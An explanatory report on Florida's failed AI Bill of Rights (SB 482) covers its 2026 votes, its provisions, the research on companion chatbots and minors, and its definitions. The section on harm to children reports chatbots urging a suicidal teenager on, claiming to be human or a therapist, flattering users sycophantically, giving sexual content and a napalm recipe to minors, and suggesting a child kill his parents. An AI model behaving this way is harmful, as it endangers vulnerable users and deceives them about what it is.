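# Florida's Proposed AI Bill of Rights (SB 482): The January 2026 Committee Vote, the Bill's Provisions and What Followed

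## The committee vote and the bill in outline

The Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights (SB 482) was a bill in the Florida Legislature that would have regulated how companies offer AI chatbots to people in the state. Governor Ron DeSantis asked for it. Its main provisions concerned companion chatbots, programs that answer in a human-like way and can keep up a relationship with a user over many conversations. On 21 January 2026 the Senate Commerce and Tourism Committee approved the bill 10–0. The full Senate passed an amended version in March, but the House of Representatives never took it up, and a second attempt failed in April.

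### The hearing

All ten committee members voted yes, six Republicans and four Democrats according to LobbyTools' *Committee Profile*. The Florida Senate's *Committee Meeting Expanded Agenda* (2026) lists the chairman as Tom Leek, the Republican who had filed the bill. A sponsor who chairs the first committee to consider his bill has little trouble getting a hearing there, so the unanimous vote is more telling than the bill's passage.

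Leek thinks that sweeping regulation of AI belongs at the national level, WFSU (2026) reported, but he did not want these protections to wait for Congress. "If we don't act, and Congress doesn't act, those protections won't exist," he said of children and vulnerable adults, as quoted in WUWF's *Florida Senate committee backs AI 'Bill of Rights'* (2026). Critics wanted the bill to address data breaches and workers' fears of losing their jobs to AI. Leek answered, according to Orlando Weekly, that he had written a consumer protection bill and had not tried to cover "the universe of things that could be done".

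Senator Carlos Guillermo Smith, an Orlando Democrat, called the bill a "strong and necessary first step", as quoted in WPTV's *Florida Senate advances AI Bill of Rights*, but asked for clearer definitions of artificial intelligence and of chatbots. He said some AI systems were already behaving in sexually explicit and abusive ways towards children, and the law had to state plainly that nobody may use AI to abuse a child sexually or emotionally. Leek, the bill's sponsor, expected parts of it to be "tightened" and hoped that the next version would have tighter definitions. The definitions matter because each duty in the bill falls on whoever fits one, and a loose definition can cover products that nobody meant to regulate. Since Leek still expected changes, the vote is good evidence that the members shared an aim, but not that they had settled on a text.

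The Florida AFL-CIO, the state's federation of labor unions, and the Christian Family Coalition, a conservative religious group, both spoke for the bill, though they are seldom on the same side. Rich Templin, the AFL-CIO's director of politics and public policy, compared AI to *Jurassic Park*, saying, "Just because you can do something doesn't necessarily mean you should." Ryan Kennedy of the Florida Citizens Alliance, an advocacy group, told the committee that a third of children were choosing AI companions for "serious interactions". He gave no source for the figure in the remarks that WUWF reported. Kennedy also said that relationships between chatbots and minors, and some adults, had ended in deaths.

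Business groups were less supportive. Associated Industries of Florida, a business lobby, spoke "for information only", meaning it took no side, according to AIF's *Daily Legislative Brief from January 21, 2026* (2026). The Capitolist's *Senate Committee Unanimously Advances “AI Bill of Rights” Proposal* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a national technology trade group, had already urged lawmakers to reject the bill, partly because it found the definitions too broad.

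### What the bill would do

The committee approved the 23-page bill as filed. It would bar companion chatbot platforms from giving an account to anyone under 18 unless a parent or guardian consents. Consenting parents could read the child's conversations and limit the hours of use. Operators of all chatbots would have to display a notice, at the start of a conversation and at least once an hour, that the user is not talking to a human. AI companies could not sell or disclose users' personal information unless nobody could reasonably link it to a person or a device. Using an AI-generated likeness of a person commercially would require consent. State and local government bodies could not buy AI from companies with certain ties to seven "foreign countries of concern", including China and Russia.

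The Department of Legal Affairs, the Florida attorney general's department, would enforce the chatbot and data rules under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act (FDUTPA), a consumer protection law that the Legislature modeled on the Federal Trade Commission Act. The Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026), which the committee's staff wrote for the hearing, describes all these provisions and the list of nine rights that gives the bill its name. It quotes the clause under which that list creates no "new or independent rights or entitlements". The bill's practical effect would therefore come from the duties it places on companies and government bodies.

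### From the governor's proposals to two bills

DeSantis announced his plans on 4 December 2025 in The Villages, a retirement community in central Florida. *Governor Ron DeSantis Announces Proposal for Citizen Bill of Rights* (Governor's Press Office, 2025) lists nine proposals on AI and five on data centers. Leek took up most of the AI proposals. SB 482 included the notice to people talking to a chatbot, the parental controls, the ban on selling identifiable data and the consent rule for a person's name, image or likeness, largely as the governor had outlined them. The bill went further on children by requiring a parent's consent before a child opens an account. The governor's list has no such requirement, though it would let parents see a child's conversations, set hours and receive warnings.

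Three of DeSantis's proposals appear in SB 482 in changed form. He wanted to stop government agencies from using DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model, or any other Chinese-made AI tool. The bill instead has a purchasing rule, which covers more countries but applies to contracts rather than use. He wanted the data that people type into AI systems to be "secure and private"; the bill deals mainly with what companies may sell or disclose and how they must handle data after removing identifying details. He also wanted to reenact Florida's existing protections against deepfakes and explicit images. The bill lists protection from such crimes among Floridians' rights, but a clause provides that the list adds nothing to existing law.

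The Senate staff's summary does not include two proposals. One would have prohibited companies from providing "licensed" therapy or mental health counseling through AI. The other would have stopped insurers from adjusting or denying a claim based solely on an AI system's output, and would have let the state's insurance regulator inspect the systems they use. The absence of the therapy proposal leaves the larger gap because the bill addresses emotional reliance on chatbots. A minor would need a parent's consent to use a companion chatbot that offers counseling, but an adult in distress would get only a recurring notice that the chatbot is not human.

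The data center proposals went into a separate bill, SB 484, sponsored by Senator Bryan Avila. DeSantis signed it into law on 7 May 2026. The law keeps the extra costs of supplying large new data centers off other customers' utility bills, according to Turner (2026) in *DeSantis signs bill adding regulations for 'hyper-scale' AI data centers*. It also adds requirements for water permits and preserves local governments' authority over planning and land development, according to FSU College of Law's *Florida's New Data Center Framework*. An independent study of the centers' effects is due by July 2027.

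SB 484 still gave DeSantis less than he had asked for, as Route Fifty's *Florida has a new law regulating AI data centers* (2026) noted. The House rewrote the bill after its members talked with the White House, according to Kiowa County Press' *Florida has new law regulating AI data centers*. The governor therefore got only the half of his AI program that covered electricity, water and land, and in a reduced form.

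### How a Florida bill becomes law

A member files a bill in one chamber, which refers it to one or more committees. Each committee can approve the bill, amend it, replace its text or never hear it. A bill that clears all its committees goes to the floor, where members amend it at a second reading and vote on it at a third. The other chamber must then pass the same text, or the first chamber must accept its changes. After that the bill goes to the governor, who can sign or veto it. Members often file a matching bill, called a companion, in the other chamber so that both chambers can work at once. The regular session ends on its 60th day, which was 13 March in 2026 according to the Florida Senate's calendar (2026), and bills that have not passed both chambers by then fail.

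SB 484 passed both chambers. Its official history, the Florida Senate's *Data Centers* (2026), shows that three Senate committees approved it without a vote against, two of them after replacing its text. The Senate passed it 37–0 on 26 February. On 11 March the House replaced the bill's text with its own and passed that version 92–16. The Senate accepted the House's version 31–6 on 13 March, the last day of the session.

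The vote of 21 January sent SB 482 to the second of its two Senate committees, Appropriations, but the bill's wording changed later. The Florida Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights* (2026), the official history of the bill, lists an amendment in Appropriations that replaced the whole text and two more amendments on the Senate floor. It also lists 13 sections of Florida's statutes for the bill as passed by the Senate, compared with 11 for the text the committee approved in January.

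The vote did not bind the House either. Representative Alex Rizo had filed an identical companion bill there, HB 1395, which was referred to four committees and subcommittees and never left the first (Florida Senate, 2026). Only about 185 of the more than 1,800 bills filed that session passed both chambers, according to a Florida Chamber of Commerce count reported by The Capitolist (2026). Lack of time does not fully explain the outcome. SB 482 reached the House on 5 March, eight days before the session ended, and the House needed only two days, 10 and 11 March, to take SB 484 from its calendar to a final vote.

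### Timeline

DeSantis tried again in April by adding AI to the agenda of a special session he had called to redraw Florida's congressional districts. Senator Jason Brodeur refiled the bill as SB 2-D, and the Florida Senate's history of it is again titled *Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights* (2026). On the session's opening day, Speaker Daniel Perez said the House would not consider the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida House Only Addressing Redistricting in Special Session* (2026).

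In September Attorney General James Uthmeier called for criminal penalties for corporations whose chatbots engage in criminal activity (Perry, 2026, *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*). In November Perez's successor, Sam Garrison, used his first speech as Speaker to call for urgent House action on AI. He also announced a new committee on advanced technology and digital security (The Miami Focal, 2026, *Florida Legislature Opens New Term With Affordability and AI Warnings*). The change of Speaker removes one obstacle, since Perez had preferred to leave the rules to the federal government, but Garrison's call for urgency does not commit him to SB 482's provisions.

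| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2025 | DeSantis announces his proposals on AI and data centers. |
| 11 December 2025 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14365, which directs federal agencies to act against certain state AI laws. |
| 22 December 2025 | Leek files SB 482 in the Senate. |
| 7 January 2026 | The Senate refers SB 482 to Commerce and Tourism and to Appropriations. |
| 9 January 2026 | Rizo files the identical HB 1395 in the House. |
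| 21 January 2026 | The Commerce and Tourism Committee approves SB 482, 10–0. |
| 18 February 2026 | The Appropriations Committee approves a replacement text, 18–0. |
| 4 March 2026 | The Senate amends the bill and passes it, 35–2. |
| 13 March 2026 | The regular session ends. SB 482 and HB 1395 die in the House. |
| 15 April 2026 | DeSantis adds an AI bill of rights to the agenda of the special session. |
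| 28 April 2026 | The Senate passes the refiled bill, SB 2-D, 37–1. |
| 29 April 2026 | SB 2-D dies in a House subcommittee. |
| 7 May 2026 | DeSantis signs SB 484, the data center bill. |
| 1 July 2026 | SB 484 takes effect. SB 482 would have taken effect on the same day. |
| 8 September 2026 | Uthmeier calls for criminal penalties for companies that run chatbots. |
| 17 November 2026 | Garrison, the new House Speaker, urges members to act on AI. |

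## Establishing the harm to children

Florida's senators had little research in front of them when they singled out companion chatbots. In their analysis for the January hearing, Senate staff described these products in two sentences, one on how they simulate human relationships and one on why children and teenagers may come to trust them. The staff cited an article on a technology website and a Federal Trade Commission press release, but no survey or study. The Senate's February analysis repeats the two sentences.

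Families made most of the public case. Megan Garcia and Sewell Setzer of Orlando, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after developing a relationship with a chatbot, joined DeSantis at a roundtable in December 2025, according to Central Florida Public Media's *DeSantis says his AI bill of rights will move forward* (2025). WTXL's *With time running out, DeSantis revives push for AI protections* reported that Mandi Furniss spoke about her son's behavior at another roundtable in March. The committee heard one statistic, Ryan Kennedy's claim that a third of children choose AI companions for "serious interactions".

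### How companion chatbots work

A companion chatbot combines a large language model, which generates text by predicting what should come next, with a character for the model to play. On Character.AI, which the Orlando boy used, people can talk to ready-made characters or create their own by entering a name, a description and a definition. They can also invent a persona for themselves, which affects how the characters respond. This account comes from Garcia's complaint, as summarized in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), an order by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida on whether her lawsuit could go ahead. Garcia alleged that even a custom character relies mainly on the company's programming and training data. If so, most of the conversation comes from the company's model rather than the few lines the user supplies, which makes it harder to blame the user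 for what the character says.

Memory makes a series of chats feel like a relationship. The software gives the model earlier messages, or stored notes about them, with each new one, so a reply can mention a quarrel or a secret from a previous conversation. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), Garcia told a US Senate subcommittee that this kind of memory "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids".

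Other features encourage people to keep talking. Character.AI's characters used filler such as "Uhm" and displayed an ellipsis as if they were typing. Many insisted that they were real people when users asked. Companion chatbots also tend to agree with users and validate what they say, which researchers call sycophancy. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a report for the children's media nonprofit Common Sense Media, describes sycophancy as part of what makes companions engaging. Constant agreement may do little harm in a chat about a video game, but a teenager in despair may need someone to disagree.

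Garcia told the subcommittee that companies chose these features to make children emotionally dependent. That motive is harder to establish than the features themselves, which anyone who uses the app can observe. Character.AI had a commercial reason to keep people interested, since it sold a $9.99 monthly subscription with faster replies and exclusive content.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

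Garcia sued in federal court in Orlando in October 2024. The defendants were Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; and Google, which had licensed the company's language model. Her claims included wrongful death, product liability and violations of FDUTPA, which SB 482 also relies on. The account below is hers. The judge had to assume it was true when deciding whether to dismiss the case, and no trial tested it.

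Her son, Sewell Setzer III, downloaded the app in April 2023, when it was rated suitable for children 12 and over. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. Another character claimed to be a licensed therapist. Within months he had become withdrawn and quit his school basketball team. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without the character Daenerys Targaryen, whom he felt he had fallen in love with. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media.

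Sewell's parents took away his phone on 23 February 2024. Five days later he found it and asked the Daenerys character what it would think if he could "come home" right then. It urged him to, and he died by suicide shortly afterwards.

That last exchange is ambiguous, because "come home" also makes sense as part of the role-play and the reply did not mention suicide. Garcia's account of the earlier conversations is more damaging to the company. She told the subcommittee that when Sewell confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never told him to talk to a human who could help, and that the platform had no way of alerting an adult. Even if the app did not cause his distress, a product offered to 12-year-olds needed a better response to a child who talked about suicide.

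It is less clear whether the app caused the harm. Sewell's decline followed his first use of Character.AI, which fits Garcia's claim, but he might also have turned to the app for comfort because he was already struggling, and both could be true. Garcia said the company had not let her see her son's final messages, calling them trade secrets.

Character.AI changed its product several times after Sewell's death:

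- In October 2024, as Garcia sued, it announced new safety features, including one that would respond to keywords related to suicide, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*.
- It later promised under-18s a separate model with stricter guidelines, and users a clearer disclaimer and a notice after an hour of chatting, Futurism reported. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* describes the teen model, which came with parental controls.
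- In October 2025 it said it would check users' ages and end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November, as Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reported. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, confirms that the chat restriction took effect.

Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several plaintiffs, called the 2025 change a "good first step" but told Fortune that Character.AI had not explained how it would verify ages while protecting privacy, or dealt with the effect of suddenly cutting off children who had become dependent on its chatbots. By the time Florida's committee voted, Character.AI's policy was stricter than the bill's parental consent rule, so the bill would have mattered more for companies that had not made the same change, or if Character.AI reversed it.

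Garcia's case ended two weeks before the vote. Judge Anne Conway had let it proceed in May 2025, after rejecting a free-speech argument for dismissal. A court filing on 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had reached a settlement with all the defendants, who also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or seek to reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The companies did not disclose the terms, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. In a joint statement quoted by Legal Newsline, the families and Character.AI said they would keep working together.

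The case settled before a judge or jury decided whether a chatbot caused Sewell's death, so it does not establish Kennedy's claim that such relationships had led to deaths.

### Where the "one-third" figure came from

Kennedy's phrase "serious interactions", as WUWF reported it, closely matches a result in Robb and Mann's survey. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, questioned 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 between 30 April and 14 May 2025. It first described AI companions to them as "like digital friends or characters" and gave Character.AI and Replika as examples. ChatGPT and Claude also counted if a teenager used them as companions.

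NORC asked the 758 teenagers who had used a companion whether they had "ever chosen to talk to an AI companion instead of a real person" for "something important or serious". A third said they had. The last column below gives the answers as approximate shares of all the teenagers surveyed.

| How often they had done so | Companion users | All teenagers surveyed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Once or twice | 17% | 12% |
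| Occasionally | 12% | 9% |
| Frequently | 4% | 3% |
| Total | 33% | 24% |

If this was Kennedy's source, he had the right number but applied it to all children, when it describes only teenagers who had used an AI companion. The survey included nobody under 13. "Are choosing" also suggests a habit, but about half of those who said yes had done it only once or twice. Robb and Mann's heading may have encouraged that reading, since it says users "choose" companions over humans for serious conversations.

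The groups are easy to confuse because the survey contains another 33% figure, the share of all teenagers who use companions for social interaction and relationships, including conversation practice, emotional support and romance. Education Week (2025) attributed this figure to companion users alone, the opposite of Kennedy's mistake. Common Sense Media's press release for the survey, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), gives the correct group for each figure.

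The survey is reasonable evidence of use, with some weaknesses. NORC drew 719 of the teenagers from a panel recruited by random sampling and the other 341 from an opt-in panel, then weighted the results to match the US population. The margin of error was 4.2 percentage points. Robb and Mann acknowledge that some respondents may have counted ordinary uses of ChatGPT, such as homework help, which would inflate the totals. Even so, Robb told Education Week, "it's likely still a lot of kids". Common Sense Media also campaigns for a ban on AI companions for minors, so it has an interest in the results, but it published several that do not help its case.

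### How widely minors use chatbots

Robb and Mann found that 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once, 52% used one at least a few times a month, and 13% used one daily. Entertainment and curiosity were the most common reasons. Only 12% of all teenagers used companions for emotional or mental health support, and 8% for romantic or flirtatious interactions.

Daily use is more common when the question covers all chatbots. For Pew Research Center's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (2025), Ipsos surveyed 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17, each paired with a parent, in September and October 2025. Nearly a third of the teenagers used chatbots daily, according to Duffy. This figure includes chatbots not designed as companions, so it cannot show how many children SB 482's parental consent rule would affect.

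The distinction between companions and other chatbots is less clear in practice. Common Sense Media (2026) surveyed children aged 9 to 17 about AI in general. More than a third of those who used AI had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, and more than half had asked it about their health or body. OpenAI, whose ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot, has also faced lawsuits over young people's suicides. This evidence is a stronger reason to regulate emotional conversations with chatbots than to regulate only the products sold as companions.

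### What chatbots have told minors

Common Sense Media assessed the AI companions Character.AI, Nomi and Replika and judged that they posed "unacceptable risks" to anyone under 18. Robb and Mann report that the systems easily produced sexual material and dangerous advice, and that one gave a recipe for napalm. They do not give the number of prompts or the failure rate, so it is unclear how often an ordinary teenager would see such replies.

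The Bureau of Investigative Journalism tested a Character.AI chatbot modeled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The chatbot continued to flirt with an adult reporter after she told it she was a child, according to Nolan. It had logged more than 3,000 conversations, and the company later removed it. The result points to a weakness in having a separate model for teenagers, which protects only users the company has identified as teenagers.

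Nolan writes that internal Meta documents obtained by Reuters suggested that the company's guidelines allowed its chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta said that the examples were inaccurate and that it had removed them. In a lawsuit, two Texas families alleged that a Character.AI chatbot had told a child to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on screen time.

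Surveys give a rough idea of how often children see something unwelcome. In Robb and Mann's survey, 34% of companion users had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did, though more than half of them had felt this only once or twice. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, one in six children who had used chatbots had seen inappropriate material, and only a third of those had told a trusted adult. Neither figure measures dangerous replies, because discomfort could come from something minor and a child may not recognize bad advice.

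### Benefits and the question of cause

Some teenagers report benefits. In Robb and Mann's survey, 39% of companion users said they had used social skills practiced with a companion in real life, most often starting conversations. Girls were more likely than boys to say so (45% versus 34%). Most users (60%) did not practice social skills with companions. The survey relied on self-reports, so it cannot show that the teenagers' skills improved.

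The survey also offers little support for the fear that companions are replacing friends. Among companion users, 80% spent more time with friends than with companions, and only 6% spent more time with companions. Two-thirds of teenagers found conversations with companions less satisfying than those with friends. James Steyer, Common Sense Media's founder, nonetheless warned in the press release of a generation "replacing human connection with machines". A survey taken at one time could still miss a gradual change, or serious dependence in a small group.

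None of these surveys can show whether companions harm minors' mental health overall. Lonely or depressed teenagers may use companions more because of how they already feel, so a link between heavy use and distress would not establish that companions cause the distress. Researchers would need to follow users and similar non-users over time, or run an experiment. Robb and Mann call for funding to study the long-term effects on adolescents' development.

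Individual tragedies don't settle whether chatbots harm children either. JURIST notes that a 15-year-old who carried out a school shooting in Wisconsin in December 2024 had used Character.AI. But if most teenagers have tried an AI companion, many of those who commit violence will have used one, even if the chatbots had no effect. JURIST also reports OpenAI's estimate that about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million users, or 0.15%, discuss suicide with it each week. The estimate covers users of all ages, and it shows how often a chatbot needs to respond well to someone in danger, but not how often it makes matters worse.

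Robb and Mann rightly argue for caution because so many teenagers use AI companions that even a low rate of harm would affect a large number. They also conclude that the potential for serious harm outweighs any benefits and that nobody under 18 should use the current products. That conclusion goes beyond their survey, which measured neither the rate of serious harm nor any improvement in teenagers' wellbeing. The evidence is stronger for rules against specific failures, such as sexual replies to children and poor responses to talk of suicide, than for keeping all minors away from companion chatbots.

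## Defining which chatbots need a parent's consent

SB 482 would require a parent's consent for a child to open an account with a companion chatbot, but not with any other kind. Senator Smith asked for clearer definitions at the January hearing, and the Appropriations Committee adopted new ones on 18 February. Leek offered them, according to the Florida Senate's *Committee Amendment* (2026), and the Senate kept his wording when it passed the bill in March.

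### The two definitions

The Florida Senate's *SB 482* (2026), as filed, and *CS for SB 482* (2026), as the Senate passed it, differ mainly in how they define the way a companion chatbot meets a user's social needs.

| Element | Bill as filed | Bill as passed by the Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Type of system | AI that converses in ordinary language and gives "adaptive, human-like responses" | The same |
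| Basic test | Capable of meeting a user's social needs | The same |
| Link to the features | "including by" | "by" |
| Humanlike features | Named as one way of meeting social needs | Not mentioned separately |
| Memory | Not mentioned | Keeps information on past sessions and preferences, to personalize the chat and encourage more of it |
| Emotional questions | Not mentioned | Asks "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions" that go beyond a direct reply |
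| Continuity | Able to sustain a relationship over several interactions | Sustains an ongoing dialogue personalized to the user |

The filed definition matches the one in California's companion chatbot law, the California Legislature's *SB243*, almost word for word. The three features in the later text closely follow New York's law on AI companions, the New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025). But New York's law covers systems "designed to simulate" a lasting humanlike relationship, while Leek kept California's "capable of". To be covered in New York, a system must also hold a dialogue about "matters personal to the user". In Florida's version the dialogue need only be personalized, so an ongoing conversation about football could count if the chatbot adapts it to the user's tastes.

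*Chatbot Definitional Approaches*, a chart by Gluck and Fryc (2026) for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, sorts companion chatbot bills into three groups by whether their definitions depend on capability, behavior or the developer's intent. It places SB 482 as filed in the capability group with California's law, and New York's law in the behavior group. The text the Senate passed combines the capability and behavior approaches.

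### Why "and" matters

The bill as filed uses the word "including", which usually introduces examples, so a chatbot might qualify by meeting social needs in a way the definition does not mention. The later text uses "by", followed by three features joined with "and". On an ordinary reading, a chatbot must have all three, so a company that removes one no longer offers a companion chatbot.

A companion app could hardly work without remembering its users, but the company could more easily instruct its model never to ask about their feelings unless invited to. The character could still remember the user, flirt, declare its love and agree with everything, since none of that requires a question. The company would then avoid all the bill's special duties towards minors, including parental consent, alerts to parents about self-harm and measures against sexual material. The only chatbot rule that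 would still apply is the hourly notice, because it covers the wider category of bots.

Removing the questions might help children if the questions mainly keep them talking. But a question can also protect a child, such as when a chatbot detects a change of mood and asks whether the user is safe. A company wanting to stay outside the definition would have a reason to drop that question too.

Both houses of New York's legislature have since passed a bill, S9051B, that prohibits certain features of AI companions for users under 18, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild. The prohibited features include unprompted emotional questions, flattery and the use of personal matters learned in an earlier session, according to the State Senate's text of the bill. A company that removed the questions would still have to obey the other prohibitions, whereas under Florida's bill the same change could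 end its duties altogether.

The words "capable of" may make Florida's definition harder to avoid. They come before the whole list, so the attorney general could argue that a chatbot qualifies if it can ask emotional questions, as almost any modern language model can, even if it seldom does. A company could reply that "retaining", "asking" and "sustaining" describe what a system actually does, and that the list would exclude very little if the ability alone were enough. The company's reading better explains the February change, but the text does not rule out the other.

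### The exclusions

Both versions exclude chatbots "used only" for customer service and certain business, research and technical purposes, which is a strict test for products with many uses. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) notes that a customer support tool may also answer general questions, and that many bills do not specify whether a tool's primary purpose determines whether the law covers it. New York's law is more lenient, excluding systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. The maker of a general-purpose assistant could try to rely on that exclusion, but under Florida's wording, one student's conversation about loneliness would be evidence that people did not use the assistant only for research.

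The Florida Bar Business Law Section's *SB 482*, a set of interim notes from its AI Task Force dated 15 January, includes one commentator's suggestion to narrow this exclusion further, to customer service that does not involve a user's "social, non-financial needs". The Senate did not adopt the edit. It would have stopped a company from using the exclusion for a chatbot confidant by labelling it customer service, but it might also have extended the consent rule to an airline's chatbot that comforted a stranded passenger.

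A chatbot in a video game falls outside the definition if it keeps to the game and does not discuss mental health, self-harm or material harmful to minors. These limits prevent a companion app from avoiding the definition merely by calling itself a game. But a developer could lose the exclusion if a player mentions suicide and the character gives the number of a crisis line, because that arguably counts as discussing self-harm. It is also unclear whether phone games qualify, because the bill's definition of a video game refers to an "electronic amusement device" and does not mention phones.

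In February the Senate extended the game exclusion to theme parks, with the same limits on what the chatbot may discuss. According to Florida Senate staff, a theme park must have at least 25 acres under one owner, permanent exhibitions, a variety of recreational activities and a million visitors a year. A small zoo with an identical chatbot guide would not qualify. The threshold is hard to justify as a safety rule, because a park's size has little to do with whether a chatbot might form a relationship with a child.

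The exclusion for smart speakers covers stand-alone devices such as Amazon's Alexa speakers, the example in the task force's notes. It does not apply if the device sustains a relationship across several interactions or is likely to produce emotional responses in the user. A speaker that sets timers clearly qualifies, but one that runs a newer language model and remembers a child's worries probably does not. The exclusion does not cover phone assistants because they are not stand-alone speakers.

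The February amendment also excluded AI tools that schools provide for teaching, tutoring or practice, and gave them separate rules on notice to parents. A tool qualifies only if nobody has "designed, marketed, or configured" it to meet a student's social needs, simulate friendship or use humanlike features to keep the student talking. Because the exclusion depends partly on who supplies the tool, a general-purpose assistant may be exempt when a school provides it for essay feedback, but the same student might need a parent's consent to use it at home.

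### Five products under both definitions

| Product | Bill as filed | Bill as passed by the Senate |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose assistant with memory | Probably a companion chatbot | Uncertain |
| Role-play companion app | Yes | Probably, unless the company removes a feature |
| Video game character | No, if it keeps to the game | No, if it keeps to the game or lacks one of the three features |
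| Theme park guide | Uncertain if it remembers visitors, otherwise probably not | No, if it keeps to the park experience and the park is large enough |
| Shop's help bot | No, if people use it only for customer service | Almost certainly not |

The general-purpose assistant is the most important of the five because so many teenagers use one. It fits the filed definition well because it gives humanlike replies and its memory lets it continue a relationship from one day to the next. Writers on California's nearly identical wording reached similar conclusions. Built In, a technology website, counts ChatGPT among the products that can be companion chatbots. Bass, Berry & Sims, a law firm, advises that a chatbot's purpose does not determine whether it is covered, unless an exemption applies. VonCannon, Ferraro and Canter also call the definition broad in *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants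 Into Liabilities*.

Under the later text, the assistant's memory and personalized dialogue probably satisfy two of the three requirements. It is harder to tell whether its emotional questions satisfy the third. If a girl writes that she has failed an exam, the assistant might suggest a study plan and then ask how she is feeling. That question is unsolicited and goes beyond a direct reply. Yet an occasional polite question seems a weak reason to treat a homework tool as a companion, and the bill does not specify how often a chatbot must ask such questions to qualify as one. The Department of Legal Affairs could have clarified this through rules, which the bill would have let it adopt.

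It is less clear whether role-play apps meet the definition. If a vampire in a story asks, "Are you afraid of me?", the question may concern the user or only the character the user is playing. An app could also forget each story when it ends, so it might not meet the definition's memory requirement. Most apps that sell a lasting relationship would still meet the definition, because companies have commercial reasons to make them remember users and ask about their feelings.

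A chatbot guide that gives theme park waiting times probably would not have met the filed definition, and it might have qualified as customer service anyway. The February change matters more for a chatbot that plays a princess and remembers a child from last summer, because it is closer to a companion. Under the later text, it is exempt as long as it talks only about the park, however attached the child becomes.

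The filed definition could have covered a shop's customer service bot only if customers used it for something else. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) raised the related question of whether repeated customer service chats could amount to a "sustained" relationship under California's law. The February text largely removes that concern, since a bot that handles refunds would rarely need to ask about a customer's emotions.

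For companies that offer several products, the definition of a platform may matter most. The bill defines a companion chatbot platform as any platform that lets users engage with companion chatbots, and it applies the consent rule to accounts on the platform. Read literally, the bill would require a social network that added one companion character to get a parent's consent for every minor's account, even if the child never talked to the character.

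### The definition of artificial intelligence

A companion chatbot must be artificial intelligence, and the Senate also changed the definition of that term. The bill as filed followed California in describing a system that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs". The later text describes a machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" to meet objectives set by humans. Florida Senate staff's analysis of SB 2-D, the April bill, gives the later definition.

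The new wording is the first part of New York's definition, which also requires the system to build models from what it perceives and use them to reach its results. Without that requirement, Florida's text could cover a simple program that recommends a shoe size from a fixed table. The filed version was better in this respect, because a program that follows a table does not obviously infer anything. The difference hardly affects companion chatbots, which by definition must also give humanlike replies and meet social needs. It matters more for the bill's duties on any "artificial intelligence technology company", which have no such limits.

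Some members of the Florida Bar's task force doubted that any definition of AI would work, because AI is a general-purpose technology. They preferred to regulate high-risk uses and measurable harms. Their main example was medicine, where they feared that banning AI from psychology or health care would deprive patients of better diagnosis and treatment. The task force's notes are not a settled position of the Bar, because they were unfinished and two of the Bar section's committees had not completed their reviews. The task force's only direct edit to the main definition of a companion chatbot was to delete the redundant word "system", which the Senate kept.

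Regulating uses would avoid arguments about chatbots that answer questions about shoe sizes, but lawmakers would still have to decide which conversations with children are risky enough to regulate. In April, the Computer & Communications Industry Association was still objecting to vague definitions in the revised approach, according to The Capitolist's *Tech Trade Group Raises Concerns Over Florida AI Bill of Rights* (2026).

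### Capability or purpose

The other main approach is to define chatbots by their purpose. Senator Burton's rival bill from the same session, the Florida Senate's *SB 1344* (2026), covers AI that exists "for the primary purpose of" simulating friendship, companionship, therapeutic communication or other emotional interaction, and has no exclusions. The Florida Bar's Business Law Section warned that a product could meet one bill's definition but not the other's, which would have complicated compliance if both had passed.

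A purpose test is less likely to cover homework assistants and help bots, which do not exist to provide friendship, so lawmakers need to list fewer exceptions. However, children may confide in a general-purpose chatbot even if its maker did not intend that use. A company could also honestly describe a companion app as interactive fiction, since many teenagers use companions for entertainment.

A capability test deals with both problems, but it covers far more products. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that such a test may reach tutoring and wellness tools whose main function is not companionship. In 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill that would have denied minors any companion chatbot "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm or other dangerous behavior. The Forum reported that he feared the bill could lead to a total ban. That objection applies less to Florida's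 bill, which would let parents consent, but many families would still have to complete a consent form for an ordinary study aid.

Eichen's *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* reports that Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska regulate any publicly available AI service that mainly simulates human conversation, whether or not it is a companion. Gluck and Fryc describe bills in Utah and Nebraska that would cover chatbots that give humanlike responses, are likely to be used by minors and have at least a million monthly users. A size threshold reduces the burden on small companies, but it would exempt a small app built entirely around romantic role-play.

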